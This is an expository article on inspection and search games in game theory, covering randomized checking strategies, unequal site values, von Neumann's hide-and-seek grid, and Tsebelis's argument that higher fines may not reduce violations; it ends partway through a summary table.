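# Inspection Games and Search Games: Detecting Hidden Violations with Limited Checks

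## Hidden violations and limited checks: the two families of games

Inspection games and search games are models in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on other people's decisions. In both, one player hides something and the other has too few checks to look everywhere or all the time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists arms control, tax auditing, fare evasion, pollution and homeland security among the uses of inspection games, and *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) adds customs patrols and quality control in supply chains. Search games have their background in the hunt for submarines during the Second World War.

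Someone hiding a violation chooses where to put it with the inspector's habits in mind, so ordinary sampling statistics, which would be enough if faults were located at random, are not. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, started from the problem that the inspected party may make detection less likely by tampering with the population from which the inspector draws a sample.

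### One violation, n sites, m checks

In the simplest case, a violator must choose exactly one of n sites for the violation, and the inspector can check m of them, where m is smaller than n. Neither sees the other's choice before choosing, and checking the violator's site always reveals the violation. The inspector scores 1 for a catch and 0 for an escape. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever the inspector gains, the violator loses.

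A fixed plan works badly for either player. Suppose there are ten sites and three checks, and the inspector always checks sites 1, 2 and 3. A violator who learns this uses site 4 and escapes every time. Rotating through the sites on a timetable is no better once the violator knows the timetable. Likewise, a violator who always uses site 7 is caught once the inspector notices. Whatever definite choices the two players make, one of them would want to change after seeing what the other had done.

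The solution is a mixed strategy, a rule that chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. A definite choice is called a pure strategy. If the inspector draws three of the ten sites at random, with every set of three equally likely, the violator runs a 30% risk at any site, because each site belongs to 36 of the 120 possible sets. With n sites and m inspections, the risk is m/n. The inspector can guarantee this probability of detection against any violator, even one who knows the rule but not which sites were drawn.

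The violator can also set a limit by choosing one of the n sites at random, each with probability 1/n. Whichever m sites the inspector then checks, the violation is at one of them with probability m/n. So the inspector can guarantee at least m/n, and the violator can hold the inspector to at most m/n. This makes m/n the value of the game, the expected payoff that each side can secure whatever the other does. The two random strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by deviating alone.

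The inspector's lottery should give every site the same probability of being checked, m/n. The probabilities for all the sites always add up to m, because the inspector checks m sites every time. If one site's probability is above m/n, another's must be below it, and the violator will go there. Suppose the inspector has three checks for ten sites, and checks each of five suspicious-looking sites with probability 40% and each of the rest with probability 20%. The average is still 30%, but a violator who knows the probabilities can choose a site with only a 20% chance of being checked. The violator also does worse by favoring one site. If the violator uses site 1 half the time and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining nine, an inspector who checks site 1 and any two others has a 61% chance of catching the violation.

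Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, credit a slightly more general version of the game to W. H. Ruckle. The violator acts on l of the n occasions, the inspector has m checks, and the payoff is the number of catches. The value is ml/n, and they describe uniform play as the only optimal play. Each site must be checked with equal probability, but the inspector can achieve this with much less randomness. With ten sites and three checks, the inspector can arrange the sites in a circle, pick a starting site at random, and check it and the next two. This requires only 10 possible plans instead of 120.

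The circular plan does worse than the full lottery when the violator needs three sites at once and the inspector needs to find only one of them. The full lottery finds at least one with probability 71%, but a violator who knows the inspector is using the circular plan can choose three neighbouring sites and cut that probability to 50%.

Under the even lottery every site carries the same risk, so a violator has no reason to prefer one to another. This is an instance of the indifference condition, which requires that all the actions a mixing player uses have the same expected payoff. A player who mixes receives an average of those actions' payoffs, so if one action yielded less than the rest, dropping it would raise the average. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) gives this argument formally. The condition also means that a player's equilibrium probabilities depend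 on the opponent's payoffs, because they must leave the opponent with nothing to exploit.

Real inspectors do not always manage to check at random. In 1997 the city treasurer of Munich complained that ticket inspectors on the city's public transport recovered only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, calculated how often they ought to check passengers and found the actual rate about right. Avenhaus suggests that the shortfall arose partly because the checks were not purely random, as habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked. This explanation is plausible, though not measured, and the model would lead one to look for this kind of problem.

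### Optional violations and certain ones

The violator above has no choice about whether to violate. In most inspection games, the player under inspection, called the inspectee, can either comply or violate, and prefers to violate when unchecked. The question is whether the inspector can deter the violation and, failing that, catch it.

In the smallest case, suppose the inspectee's payoff is 0 for complying, d for an uncaught violation and −b for a caught one. If the inspector chooses m of the n sites by an even lottery, a violation is caught with probability m/n. Violating is then worse than complying when m/n exceeds d/(b + d), the threshold that Avenhaus derives for a general chance of detection. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, the threshold is one in five. If the inspector can check only one of ten sites, the inspectee violates, because the expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. With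 three checks, that payoff falls to 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, and the inspectee complies.

The inspector with three checks then catches nobody, which is the best possible result. In Avenhaus's model, the inspector ranks compliance first, a detected violation second and an undetected one last. Both players thus prefer compliance to a caught violation, so the game is no longer zero-sum. A record without catches is also hard to interpret, because an inspector who deters every violation and one whose plan every violator can predict both catch nobody.

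Arms-control officials and political scientists have often objected that analysts who use these games assume a state might cheat on an agreement it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that even someone who expects compliance needs this assumption, because showing that compliance is an equilibrium requires working out what a state would get by cheating. This seems right as a defense of the method, though it does not show how likely any particular state is to cheat.

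Ferguson and Melolidakis model compulsory and optional violations with one game between a customs inspector and a smuggler. The inspector wins 1 for catching the smuggler in the act, 0 if the smuggler gets through, and an amount q between 0 and 1 if the smuggler never tries. At q = 1, the smuggler loses as much by not trying as by being caught, so the smuggler may as well try, and the game reduces to one in which the violation is certain to happen. At lower values of q, the smuggler loses less by not trying and is easier to deter.

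So far the checks themselves cost nothing. When they do, an inspector who expects compliance would rather save the expense. Kolokoltsov and colleagues give a numerical example, with the inspectee's payoff first in each cell:

| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectee violates | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Inspectee complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

None of the four cells is an equilibrium on its own. If the inspector checks, the inspectee complies; if the inspectee complies, the inspector stops checking; the inspectee then violates, and the inspector starts checking again. In equilibrium, each player randomizes so that the other is indifferent between their two options. If the inspector checks with probability 2/3, a violation is worth (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(2) = 0 to the inspectee, the same as compliance. If the inspectee violates with probability 1/4, checking and not checking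 are both worth −1/2 to the inspector. Violations continue at a steady rate because the inspector would have no reason to check without them.

In a search game, by contrast, a hider has always hidden an object, a searcher looks until finding it, and the payoff is usually the time this takes. The hider cannot decline to hide and the model has no penalty, so deterrence does not arise and a zero-sum game is the natural form. Suppose one of n identical boxes contains the object and the searcher opens the boxes one at a time in random order. The object is among the first m boxes with probability m/n, as in the inspection problem, but here this holds for every m at once. The searcher therefore needs (n + 1)/2 looks on average, or 5.5 for ten boxes. If the hider chooses the box uniformly at random, no searcher can do better on average, so (n + 1)/2 is the value of the game. Lidbetter shows that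 the circular trick also works here, with the searcher starting at a random box and going round.

The border between the families is blurred. Hohzaki (2007), in *A Multi-Stage Search Allocation Game with the Payoff of Detection Probability*, studied a search game in which the searcher tries to make detection likely rather than quick, while the evader moves about with limited energy. Conversely, in some inspection models the inspector's loss grows with each day that a violation goes unnoticed. The families are better distinguished by whether the hiding player can choose to hide nothing than by whether the payoff is a probability or a time.

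### Where the games came from

*Search Games* (Hohzaki, 2016) traces search theory to two wartime efforts, air defence in England and the U.S. Navy's operations against German submarines. According to Hohzaki, its academic study began with Koopman's *Search and Screening* (1946), which set out methods from the Navy's work. Search games applied game theory to these problems by treating the target as a player that chooses its own strategy.

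Research on inspection games began with disarmament. In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958) asked whether inspectors could police a ban on making missiles and testing bombs. The book included a paper on sampling and reports from three "evasion teams", which worked out how a country might get round the inspectors. Its main argument used no game theory, but it already set inspectors against evaders. Melman concluded that no system could guarantee perfect compliance and that a workable one did not need to, partly because a country secretly building missiles would have to hide work at many points at once, while inspectors needed to succeed at only a few. For example, inspectors who check three of ten sites at random have a 71% chance of detecting a violation that needs three sites, compared with 30% for a violation at a single site.

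In the early 1960s the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection. Dresher's 1962 memorandum for RAND works out how an inspector should use a fixed number of checks over a fixed period. These could be checks of items from an assembly line, under a limit on military production, or of seismic events, under a ban on nuclear tests. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped the zero-sum assumption and let the inspector announce a mixed strategy in advance. The other player has already promised to comply, so it cannot respond by openly threatening to break that promise.

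Analysts continued to take their problems from treaties. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides this work into periods. Until about 1968, analysts worked mainly on the test ban and paid more attention to strategy than to measurement error. After the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, they turned to accounting for nuclear material, where measurement error matters a great deal, and had to add statistics to their models. The period after 1985 brought agreements on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons, along with what many saw as failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea. Civilian uses developed over the same years, and the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) covers auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

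Search games began separately, and writers often date them from Rufus Isaacs's 1965 book, in which a hider chooses a point in a region and a searcher chooses a path through it. Lidbetter points out that a game with separate hiding places appeared slightly earlier, in Bram's *A 2-Player N-Region Search Game* (1963), an interim memorandum for the Operations Evaluation Group, a naval research body in Washington. In 1979 Shmuel Gal extended Isaacs's idea to networks and allowed the hider either to stay put or to move.

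## Choosing which sites to check

The even lottery, which checks each site with probability m/n, is optimal when a violator gains the same amount at every site. Usually the gains differ. A smuggler earns more at a busy port than in a fishing harbor, and if both are equally likely to be checked, the smuggler can choose the port at no extra risk.

### Sites of unequal value

Suppose the violator gains v_i and the inspector loses v_i when a violation at site i goes undetected, and neither gains or loses anything when it is detected. The inspector has m checks, and checking a site always detects any violation there. If the inspector checks site i with probability x_i, the violator's expected gain from a violation there is (1 − x_i)v_i. The violator chooses the site where this gain is largest, so the inspector chooses the probabilities to make the largest gain as small as possible.

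Imagine the inspector adding effort gradually. It goes first to the most valuable site, whose worth to the violator falls until it matches that of the next site. From then on the inspector has to bring both down together, until they match a third, and so on. When the checks run out, K sites have come down to a common level V, and the other sites were never worth more than V. For each of the K sites (1 − x_i)v_i = V, which gives

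x_i = 1 − V/v_i.

These probabilities add up to m. Adding them over the K sites gives K − V × Σ(1/v_i) = m, and so

V = (K − m) / Σ(1/v_i).

The violator can guarantee the same amount, V, by attacking each of the K sites with probability proportional to 1/v_i. Each of these sites that goes unchecked then adds 1/Σ(1/v_i) to the inspector's expected loss. Whichever m sites the inspector checks, at least K − m of the K go unchecked, so the expected loss is at least (K − m)/Σ(1/v_i), which equals V. Since each side can guarantee V, it is the value of the game. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) proves a more general result that reduces to this one when the two players agree on the value of each site.

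Suppose an inspector can check one of four sites, worth 10, 5, 2 and 1. With K = 2, V is 1/(0.1 + 0.2), or 3.33. The inspector checks the site worth 10 with probability 2/3 and the site worth 5 with probability 1/3. The other two sites get no checks, because a violator there earns at most 2, less than V, even with no risk of being caught. K = 3 is too large, because it would give the site worth 2 a probability of −25%. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025), in *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*, derive similar formulas for a defender who commits first, and they also need conditions on the rewards and costs to ensure that the results are valid probabilities.

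More checks bring in more sites:

| Checks | V | Site worth 10 | Site worth 5 | Site worth 2 | Site worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 87.5% | 75% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 94% | 89% | 72% | 44% |

Simpler rules do worse. If the inspector has one check and chooses among the four sites with equal probability, the violator can earn 7.5 on average at the best site. Making the probability proportional to each site's value lowers that to 4.44.

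The violator attacks the site worth 10 only a third of the time and the site worth 5 two-thirds of the time, because these odds make the inspector indifferent between checking one site and the other. If the violator chose each site half the time, a check would save 5 on average at the better site and 2.5 at the other. The inspector would then always check the better site, and the violator would earn 2.5 instead of 3.33. If the better site's value rises from 10 to 20, the inspector checks it more often (80%) and the violator attacks it less often (20%).

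It would therefore be a mistake to move checks to the site worth 5 because most violations occur there. If the inspector swapped the two probabilities, a violation at the site worth 10 would bring the violator 6.67 on average, twice the equilibrium amount. The formula also assumes the values are known, and an inspector who has to learn them from where violators strike could be misled in the same way.

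The inspector still has to turn the probabilities into actual plans. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 sites out of 100, far too many to give each a probability. *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (2023) first finds only the chance that each location is inspected, then turns those chances into plans. The second step is easy in the game here, where the inspector has two checks. The inspector lays the probabilities end to end on a line, so that the site worth 10 covers 0 to 0.875, the site worth 5 covers 0.875 to 1.625, and the site worth 2 covers 1.625 to 2. The inspector then picks a random point between 0 and 1, and checks the site at that point and the site exactly one unit further on. This means checking the two most valuable sites together 62.5% of the time, and the site worth 2 with one of them otherwise.

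This no longer works when some sites cost more to check than others. Suppose the budget is 3 and each of two sites costs 2. Checking each site with probability 75% would cost 3 on average, but the budget covers only one site per inspection, so equal probabilities can be at most 50%. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (2017) studies a search game of this kind and shows that finding the searcher's best reply to a given hiding strategy is a knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a budget. It also shows that an efficient method can approximate the optimal strategies as closely as desired.

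All of this assumes that a violation is certain. If the inspectee may comply, and pays a fine when caught, the inspector can no longer ignore the low-value sites. To deter violations everywhere, each site i must be checked with probability at least v_i/(v_i + fine). With a fine of 12, these thresholds are 45%, 29%, 14% and 8% for the four sites. They add up to 97%, so a single check is enough if the inspector chooses the site at random with at least these probabilities. The plan that is best against a certain violation would never check the site worth 2, so a violation there would go unpunished.

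Deutsch and colleagues also examine what happens when some sites are hard to inspect. In one example with seven sites, 122 units of inspection effort are enough to reduce the violator's gain to zero everywhere. They then cap the effort the inspector can spend at two of the sites. At one of these, a violation still yields 10 even after the most thorough inspection the cap allows, so the violator's payoff never falls below 10, and effort beyond 55 units doesn't reduce it further.

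They report a stranger result, that extra resources can lower the inspector's payoff in games that are not zero-sum. In the same example without caps, the two best sites are worth 30 and 25 to the violator, and each unit of effort at a site reduces its value by 1. With less than 5 units, the inspector puts everything into the best site and the violator goes there anyway. Just above 5 units, the sites are equally attractive, and the violator goes to the second one a third of the time, although it has received almost no effort. The inspector's return from inspections drops from 50 to 33 and does not recover until the budget reaches 7.5 units.

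However, the plotted return leaves out the basic damage that a violation does at each site. With that damage included, the drop at 5 units occurs only if the damage at the best site is less than 50 above the damage at the second. This drop cannot occur in the zero-sum game, where V always falls as checks are added.

In practice, someone has to assign a value to each site. *Verifying the absence of undeclared activities* (Canty and Avenhaus, 1996) derives inspection probabilities for locations within a state from a subjective assessment of each location's importance. Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors also choose sites by a lottery with unequal chances. According to *Optimal Site Selection for CWC Inspection* (2018), there is general agreement that a site's chance should rise with a technical score, calculated by an agreed formula, but member states have disagreed about how the chance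 should depend on the score. If the score measures a site's value to a violator, the game suggests one possible rule, in which the chance is zero for scores up to V, then rises quickly and levels off.

### Hide-and-seek on a grid

In 1953 John von Neumann published a game in which a single check covers several hiding places. The hider chooses a cell in a square grid, and the seeker chooses one row or column. Each cell contains a positive number that both players know. If the seeker's row or column includes the hider's cell, the hider pays the seeker the number in that cell as a fine for being found, unlike v_i, which was a prize for escaping. Otherwise the hider pays nothing.

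The hider should use cells that do not share a row or column, so that checking one line finds at most one of them. A grid with n rows has room for n such cells. If the hider chooses among them with probability proportional to 1/fine, the average fine is the same whichever line is checked, and equals 1 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the fines. The hider minimizes this average by choosing the n cells whose fines have the largest sum of reciprocals. Finding those cells is the assignment problem, a standard problem in operations research in which n workers are matched to n jobs to maximize total value, given the value of each worker in each job.

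Flood (1968), in *The Hide and Seek Game of Von Neumann*, works through a small grid:

| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2 | 10 |
| Bottom row | 1 | 2 |

Two pairs of cells do not share a line. The reciprocals of the fines add up to 1 for the pair with two fines of 2, and to 1.1 for the pair with fines of 10 and 1. The hider uses the second pair, hiding in the cell with the fine of 1 with probability 10/11 and in the cell with the fine of 10 with probability 1/11. The average payment is 1/1.1, or 10/11, slightly less than the fine of 1 the hider would pay by always using the cheapest cell.

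The seeker's strategy comes from the same calculation. Each row and column gets a weight, chosen so that the two weights at every cell add up to at least the reciprocal of that cell's fine and the total of all the weights is as low as possible. By the duality theorem of linear programming (optimization under linear constraints), this lowest total equals the highest total in the assignment problem, which is 1.1 in the example. The weights here are 0 for the top row, 1/2 for the bottom row, 1/2 for the left column and 1/10 for the right column. Dividing them by 1.1 gives the probabilities with which the seeker checks each row and column, which are 0, 5/11, 5/11 and 1/11. Against this strategy, the hider pays an average of 10/11 in three of the cells and 12/11 in the bottom right one, so the hider avoids that cell.

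A grid with 20 rows has more than two quintillion sets of cells in which no two share a line. Because of this link, fast methods for the assignment problem can find the best set without listing them all. Flood programmed the game on a time-shared computer as a demonstration, because players found it interesting and the machine could solve it easily.

Adler, Bullinger and Vazirani (2024), in *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem*, explain why the payments are reciprocals with the example of a manager who stages tennis matches. If a full match between two players brings in a surplus of 10, earning one unit of surplus takes a tenth of a match, so the manager pays a tenth when the seeker names one of the two players. The payment measures how much of a scarce resource one unit of surplus uses up. They extend von Neumann's construction to much larger classes of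 linear programs. In these too, the value of the game is the reciprocal of the program's value when the program has an optimal solution.

### Dividing effort instead of counting checks

The models so far treat a check as all or nothing, but inspectors can also divide their time, and a one-hour inspection may be worth more or less than half of a two-hour one. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2004) models an inspector with a fixed amount of effort and two independent inspectees, either of whom may violate. The model is motivated by the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The detection function gives the probability of finding a violation for a given amount of effort spent looking for it.

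If this function is concave, so that each extra hour adds less than the one before, the inspector should divide the effort between the inspectees in a fixed way. If it is convex, so that each extra hour adds more, the inspector should put all the effort into one inspectee chosen at random.

Suppose an inspector has one unit of effort to use on two identical inspectees. If the detection probability is the square root of the effort, a concave function, giving each inspectee half a unit finds a violation with probability 71%. Spending the whole unit on one chosen at random finds it with probability 50%, because the inspector picks the wrong one half the time. If the detection probability is instead the square of the effort, a convex function, splitting the effort finds a violation with probability only 25%, while the random choice still gives 50%.

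When the amount of inspection effort is uncertain, an inspectee's risk of detection is the average of the risks at each possible amount. If risk is a concave function of effort, as it might be in an audit that starts with the most revealing documents, this average is lower than the risk at the average amount, so randomizing wastes effort. If the function is convex, the average is higher. This might be the case for an inventory that reveals a missing item only when it is nearly complete.

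Misjudging the shape of the function wastes a lot of effort. If a 40% risk of detection is enough to deter each inspectee, the convex function requires 0.89 units of effort with a random choice and 1.26 units, or 41% more, with an even split. The concave function requires 0.32 units with an even split and 0.64 with a random choice. Avenhaus and Kilgour conclude that rules that fix the distribution of effort in advance can cause significant inefficiency. A treaty that promises every member the same amount of attention is such a rule, and it is inefficient unless returns to effort diminish.

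In many real inspections, the chance of finding a violation probably rises slowly in the first hours, then faster, and levels off after several days. In that case, the inspector should find the visit length that gives the highest chance of detection per hour, and make visits of that length to as many randomly chosen sites as the budget allows. This is one reason to treat checks as whole units, as the lottery models do.

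Other work extends the analysis to more than two inspectees. *An inspection game with multiple inspectees* (2007) gives a method for finding an equilibrium when an inspector assigns staff to facilities in several countries. *Determining all Nash equilibria in a (bi-linear) inspection game* (Deutsch, Golany and Rothblum, 2011) gives explicit formulas for every equilibrium between one agency and many inspectees.

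### When checking the wrong place does harm

So far, the only drawback of checking the wrong site has been losing the chance to check another. In some settings the check also does harm, as when an unnecessary biopsy hurts a patient or pesticide sprayed on pest-free land kills native species.

Such problems fit naturally into a family that W. H. Ruckle named geometric games in a 1983 book. Each player chooses a permitted subset of some set, and the payoff depends on the two subsets and their overlap. The lottery with m checks and l violations is one of these games, and according to Ferguson and Melolidakis, Ruckle called it the Simple Point Capture Game. Games in Ruckle's tradition usually reward the searcher for overlap, but *Alignment Games* (Lopes Gerum and Lidbetter, 2025) penalizes both kinds of mismatch instead. "Alignment" here refers to how well the searched area lines up with the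 hidden one and is unrelated to artificial intelligence.

If the hider chooses the set H and the searcher the set S, the hider receives, and the searcher loses,

C(S \ H) + Π(H \ S).

Here C is the cost of S \ H, the part the searcher covered needlessly, and Π is the penalty for H \ S, the part the searcher missed. The hider may be an opponent or a stand-in for the worst that nature could do.

Lopes Gerum and Lidbetter solve the game on a circle of length 1, where each player chooses an arc of any length. The searcher loses c per unit of length searched needlessly and p per unit of hidden length missed. Each player should start their arc at a random point. The hider's arc should have length c/(c + p) and the searcher's p/(c + p), and the value of the game is cp/(c + p).

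Suppose a pest may have infested part of the shore of a round lake. Spraying the whole shore when it is clean does damage of 1, and leaving it all untreated when it is all infested does damage of 3. The searcher should spray a randomly placed three-quarters of the shore. The expected damage is then 0.75 however much of the shore is infested. If none is, the spraying does damage of 0.75, and if all of it is, the untreated quarter does damage of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. This is less than the damage of 1 that the searcher risks by spraying everything, or the 3 risked by spraying nothing.

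The hider in this example infests only a quarter of the shore, and would infest less if missed pests did more damage. The hider wants to leave the searcher without a good choice. With a quarter infested, spraying a random stretch of shore does as much harm on average as it prevents. A searcher who knew that 10% was infested would do best to spray nothing and accept damage of 0.3, while one who knew that 40% was infested would do best to spray everything, with damage of 0.6.

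When the same game is played on several separate sites and neither player is limited in how many to choose, each site can be treated independently. The searcher checks a site with probability p/(c + p), where c is that site's cost of a needless check and p is its penalty for a missed violation. A limit on either player makes the choices at different sites depend on each other. Suppose the four sites worth 10, 5, 2 and 1 have these numbers as both c and p, and the hider must use exactly one site. The hider then chooses between the sites worth 10 and 5 with equal probability. The searcher may check any number of sites, but one optimal plan is to check nothing with probability 3/4 and only the site worth 10 with probability 1/4. The expected loss is 7.5, and checking more sites cannot reduce it.

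## Whether to check at all: why higher fines may not reduce violations

An inspector with a fixed number of free checks will use all of them and only has to choose where. When each inspection takes money or time, the inspector also has to choose whether to inspect at all. In this game, a higher fine leads to fewer inspections at equilibrium but does not change the violation rate.

### The two probabilities

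Take the earlier game with costly checks and give it new payoffs. An uncaught violation gives the inspectee 4 and costs the inspector 10. A caught one costs the inspectee 6 and the inspector 3, because catching it limits the damage without undoing it. Inspecting a complier costs the inspector 1. The inspectee's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
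| Inspectee violates | −6, −3 | 4, −10 |
| Inspectee complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

As before, no cell is an equilibrium, so both players randomize. Let q be the probability that the inspector inspects. A violation then earns the inspectee 4(1 − q) − 6q, or 4 − 10q, and compliance earns 0. If q is below 0.4, the inspectee always violates, and the inspector would want to inspect every time. If q is above 0.4, the inspectee never violates, and the inspector would want to stop inspecting. The inspectee is indifferent only when q = 0.4.

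Let p be the probability that the inspectee violates. On average, the inspector loses 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p by inspecting and 10p by not inspecting. These losses are equal when p = 1/8. At equilibrium, the inspector inspects 40% of the time and the inspectee violates 12.5% of the time. The inspectee earns 0 on average, no more than it would by complying, and the inspector loses 1.25.

Other payoffs lead to the same pair of formulas. If the inspectee gains g from an uncaught violation and loses f from a caught one, and the inspector loses u from an uncaught violation, h from a caught one and c from inspecting a complier, then

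q = g/(g + f) and p = c/(c + u − h).

The formula for q is the deterrence threshold met earlier. It contains only the inspectee's payoffs, and the formula for p only the inspector's.

If a legislator doubles the inspectee's loss from a caught violation, from 6 to 12, q becomes 4/16, so inspections fall from 40% to 25%. Violations stay at 1/8 because f does not appear in the formula for p.

The adjustment might go like this. When the fine rises, the inspector is still inspecting 40% of the time, so the expected payoff from a violation is 4 − 16 × 0.4 = −2.4 and inspectees stop violating. The inspector then pays for visits that find nothing and cuts back. Once inspections drop below 25%, violating becomes profitable again, and violations increase until they are common enough to make inspecting worthwhile.

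The inspector does not benefit either. The expected loss is 10p whenever the inspector is indifferent, so it remains 1.25. The saving on inspections exactly offsets the added loss from uncaught violations, which rise from 7.5% to 9.4% of all occasions.

### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result famous in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), which compares two decisions. Someone without an umbrella who is deciding whether to go out needs the probability of rain, which does not depend on what anyone decides. A driver deciding whether to speed seems to need the probability of meeting the police in the same way. An analyst who treats the police like the weather concludes that a higher fine means less speeding, which is the conclusion of the economic theory of crime that Gary Becker founded in 1968. Tsebelis called this mistake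 the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as though he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

Tsebelis's model assumes that drivers prefer to speed when the police are absent and obey when they are present, and that the police prefer to enforce the law when drivers speed but not when drivers obey. These preferences rule out an equilibrium in which each side always makes the same choice, leaving only the mixed equilibrium with the two probabilities derived above. Tsebelis stated the conclusion in the title of a paper a year later, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990).

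A single driver on a single day can treat the police like rain, because at equilibrium the chance of an inspection is 40% whatever that driver does, and the ordinary expected value calculation is correct. A legislator who uses the same calculation to forecast the effect of a new fine is mistaken to hold the 40% fixed. Tsebelis explains the difference by saying that the probability of enforcement changes with whether people obey, which is true of drivers as a group over time but not of one driver whom no officer has yet seen.

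Tsebelis also applied the argument to economic sanctions and management. If threatened sanctions would cost a country more than its misbehavior is worth, their exact size has no effect on how often it misbehaves. If they would cost less, it always misbehaves. He argued that managers should raise both rewards and punishments, because either lets them monitor less, though neither makes subordinates more obedient. The running example suggests that this benefit depends on who bears the damage from violations. A higher fine would help a manager who pays for monitoring but doesn't feel the damage, while an inspector who bears both gains nothing from it.

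Tsebelis's empirical support was indirect. Research had established that frequent enforcement reduces crime, but studies of the size of penalties disagreed, and a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences found the evidence too weak for any firm policy conclusion. These mixed results would be expected if the size of penalties had no effect, but also if it had an effect that the data hid. Tsebelis mentions that legislators tend to raise penalties when crime is rising, which could hide such an effect.

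### Where the argument can break

The conclusion follows from the model, but whether it holds for a particular agency depends on several conditions that are easy to miss in the two-by-two table.

The result holds only if the inspector responds to the violation rate. If a police force sends out the same patrols every week regardless of what they find, the inspection rate stays at 40%, a fine of 12 makes violations unprofitable on average, and Becker is right. Tsebelis accepts that violations will fall in the short run. The model does not specify how long the short run is, and for an agency that sets its budget once a year and its priorities once a decade, it could last longer than the policy.

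For a higher fine to leave the violation rate unchanged, it also must not change the inspector's payoffs. If the inspector keeps the extra 6 that a caught violator pays, a caught violation is worth +3 to the inspector instead of −3, and the violation probability falls from 1/8 to 1/14. If heavier penalties instead mean longer trials, so that a caught violation gives the inspector −5, the probability rises from 1/8 to 1/6.

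The formula also assumes that each inspection costs the same however many there are, but an agency that inspects less can drop its most costly visits first. If the cost of a visit, to compliers and violators alike, falls from 1 to 0.5 when the inspection rate falls to 25%, the violation probability halves, to 1/16. The higher fine then does reduce violations, because it makes inspection cheaper. For most agencies, costs that rise with the number of inspections seem more realistic to me than a constant cost.

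Tsebelis's result also requires both players to randomize before and after the fine changes. If a caught violation still left the inspectee with a profit, the inspectee would always violate, and raising the fine enough to turn that profit into a loss would cut violations from 100% to 12.5%. A shortage of inspectors has the same effect. Suppose the inspector can visit at most 30% of the time. With a loss of 6 when caught, a violation earns 4 − 10 × 0.3 = 1 on average, so the inspectee always violates and the inspector inspects as often as possible. Once the loss exceeds 9.33, a 30% risk is enough to deter, and violations drop to 12.5%. The result therefore applies to inspectors who could inspect more than they do. A higher fine may work well for an agency that already uses every inspector it has.

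The equilibrium also depends on whether the inspector can commit to an inspection rate. Tsebelis finds the same equilibrium when the police choose their enforcement rate first, because police who set a higher rate would see no violations and want to cut back. This assumes that they cannot hold themselves to the rate they chose. An inspector who could credibly announce a rate slightly above 40% would get full compliance and lose about 0.4 instead of 1.25.

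With more than two actions, the claim becomes weaker. Tsebelis argues that changing one player's payoffs either leaves that player's probabilities alone or changes which actions the player mixes, which can make a large difference. Suppose the running example also includes a minor violation. The inspectee gains 1 if uncaught and loses 3 if caught, while the inspector loses 4 if it goes uncaught and 3 if it is caught. At the 40% inspection rate, the inspectee would lose on average by committing it, so the equilibrium doesn't change. Now suppose the inspectee's loss when caught for the serious violation rises from 6 to 16. Inspecting 20% of the time would be enough to deter that violation, but the inspectee would then gain 0.2 on average from the minor one. In the new equilibrium, the inspector inspects 25% of the time, and the inspectee never commits the serious violation but commits the minor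 one half the time. The inspector is worse off, losing 2 on average instead of 1.25.

Tsebelis also states that a two-player game without an equilibrium in definite choices has exactly one mixed equilibrium. This is true when each player has two actions, but not in general. If one of the actions in the table had an exact duplicate, the player could split its probability between the two copies in any way, so there would be many mixed equilibria.

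Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that Tsebelis's criticism of policy analysis based on decision theory still held after several replies. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reached the same conclusion about fines in two models, one where neither side knows the other's payoffs exactly and one with several strategies. More recently, however, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, studied populations of imitators and found that high penalties do suppress crime when the populations are finite.

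### Why a bonus can make things worse

Rewarding compliance can increase violations. Suppose the inspector pays a bonus of 1 to every inspectee found complying. Complying is now worth q on average to the inspectee, so the inspector must inspect just often enough that 4 − 10q = q, which gives q = 4/11, or 36%. Inspecting a complier now costs the inspector 2, so the formula for p gives 2/(2 + 10 − 3) = 2/9, and violations rise from 12.5% to 22%.

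The bonus makes it more expensive to inspect honest inspectees, so the inspector is willing to inspect only if violations are more common. They become more common because the inspector inspects less and the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating. The inspector's expected loss rises from 1.25 to 2.22.

The effect of a bonus on violations depends on who pays for it. Tsebelis examined welfare policies that make an honest life more attractive and concluded that they reduce enforcement and leave crime unchanged. In that model the police do not pay for the welfare, so their payoffs stay the same. Similarly, if the treasury paid the bonus in the running example, inspections would still fall to 36%, but violations would stay at 12.5%.

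| Change to the running example | Inspections | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 12.5% |
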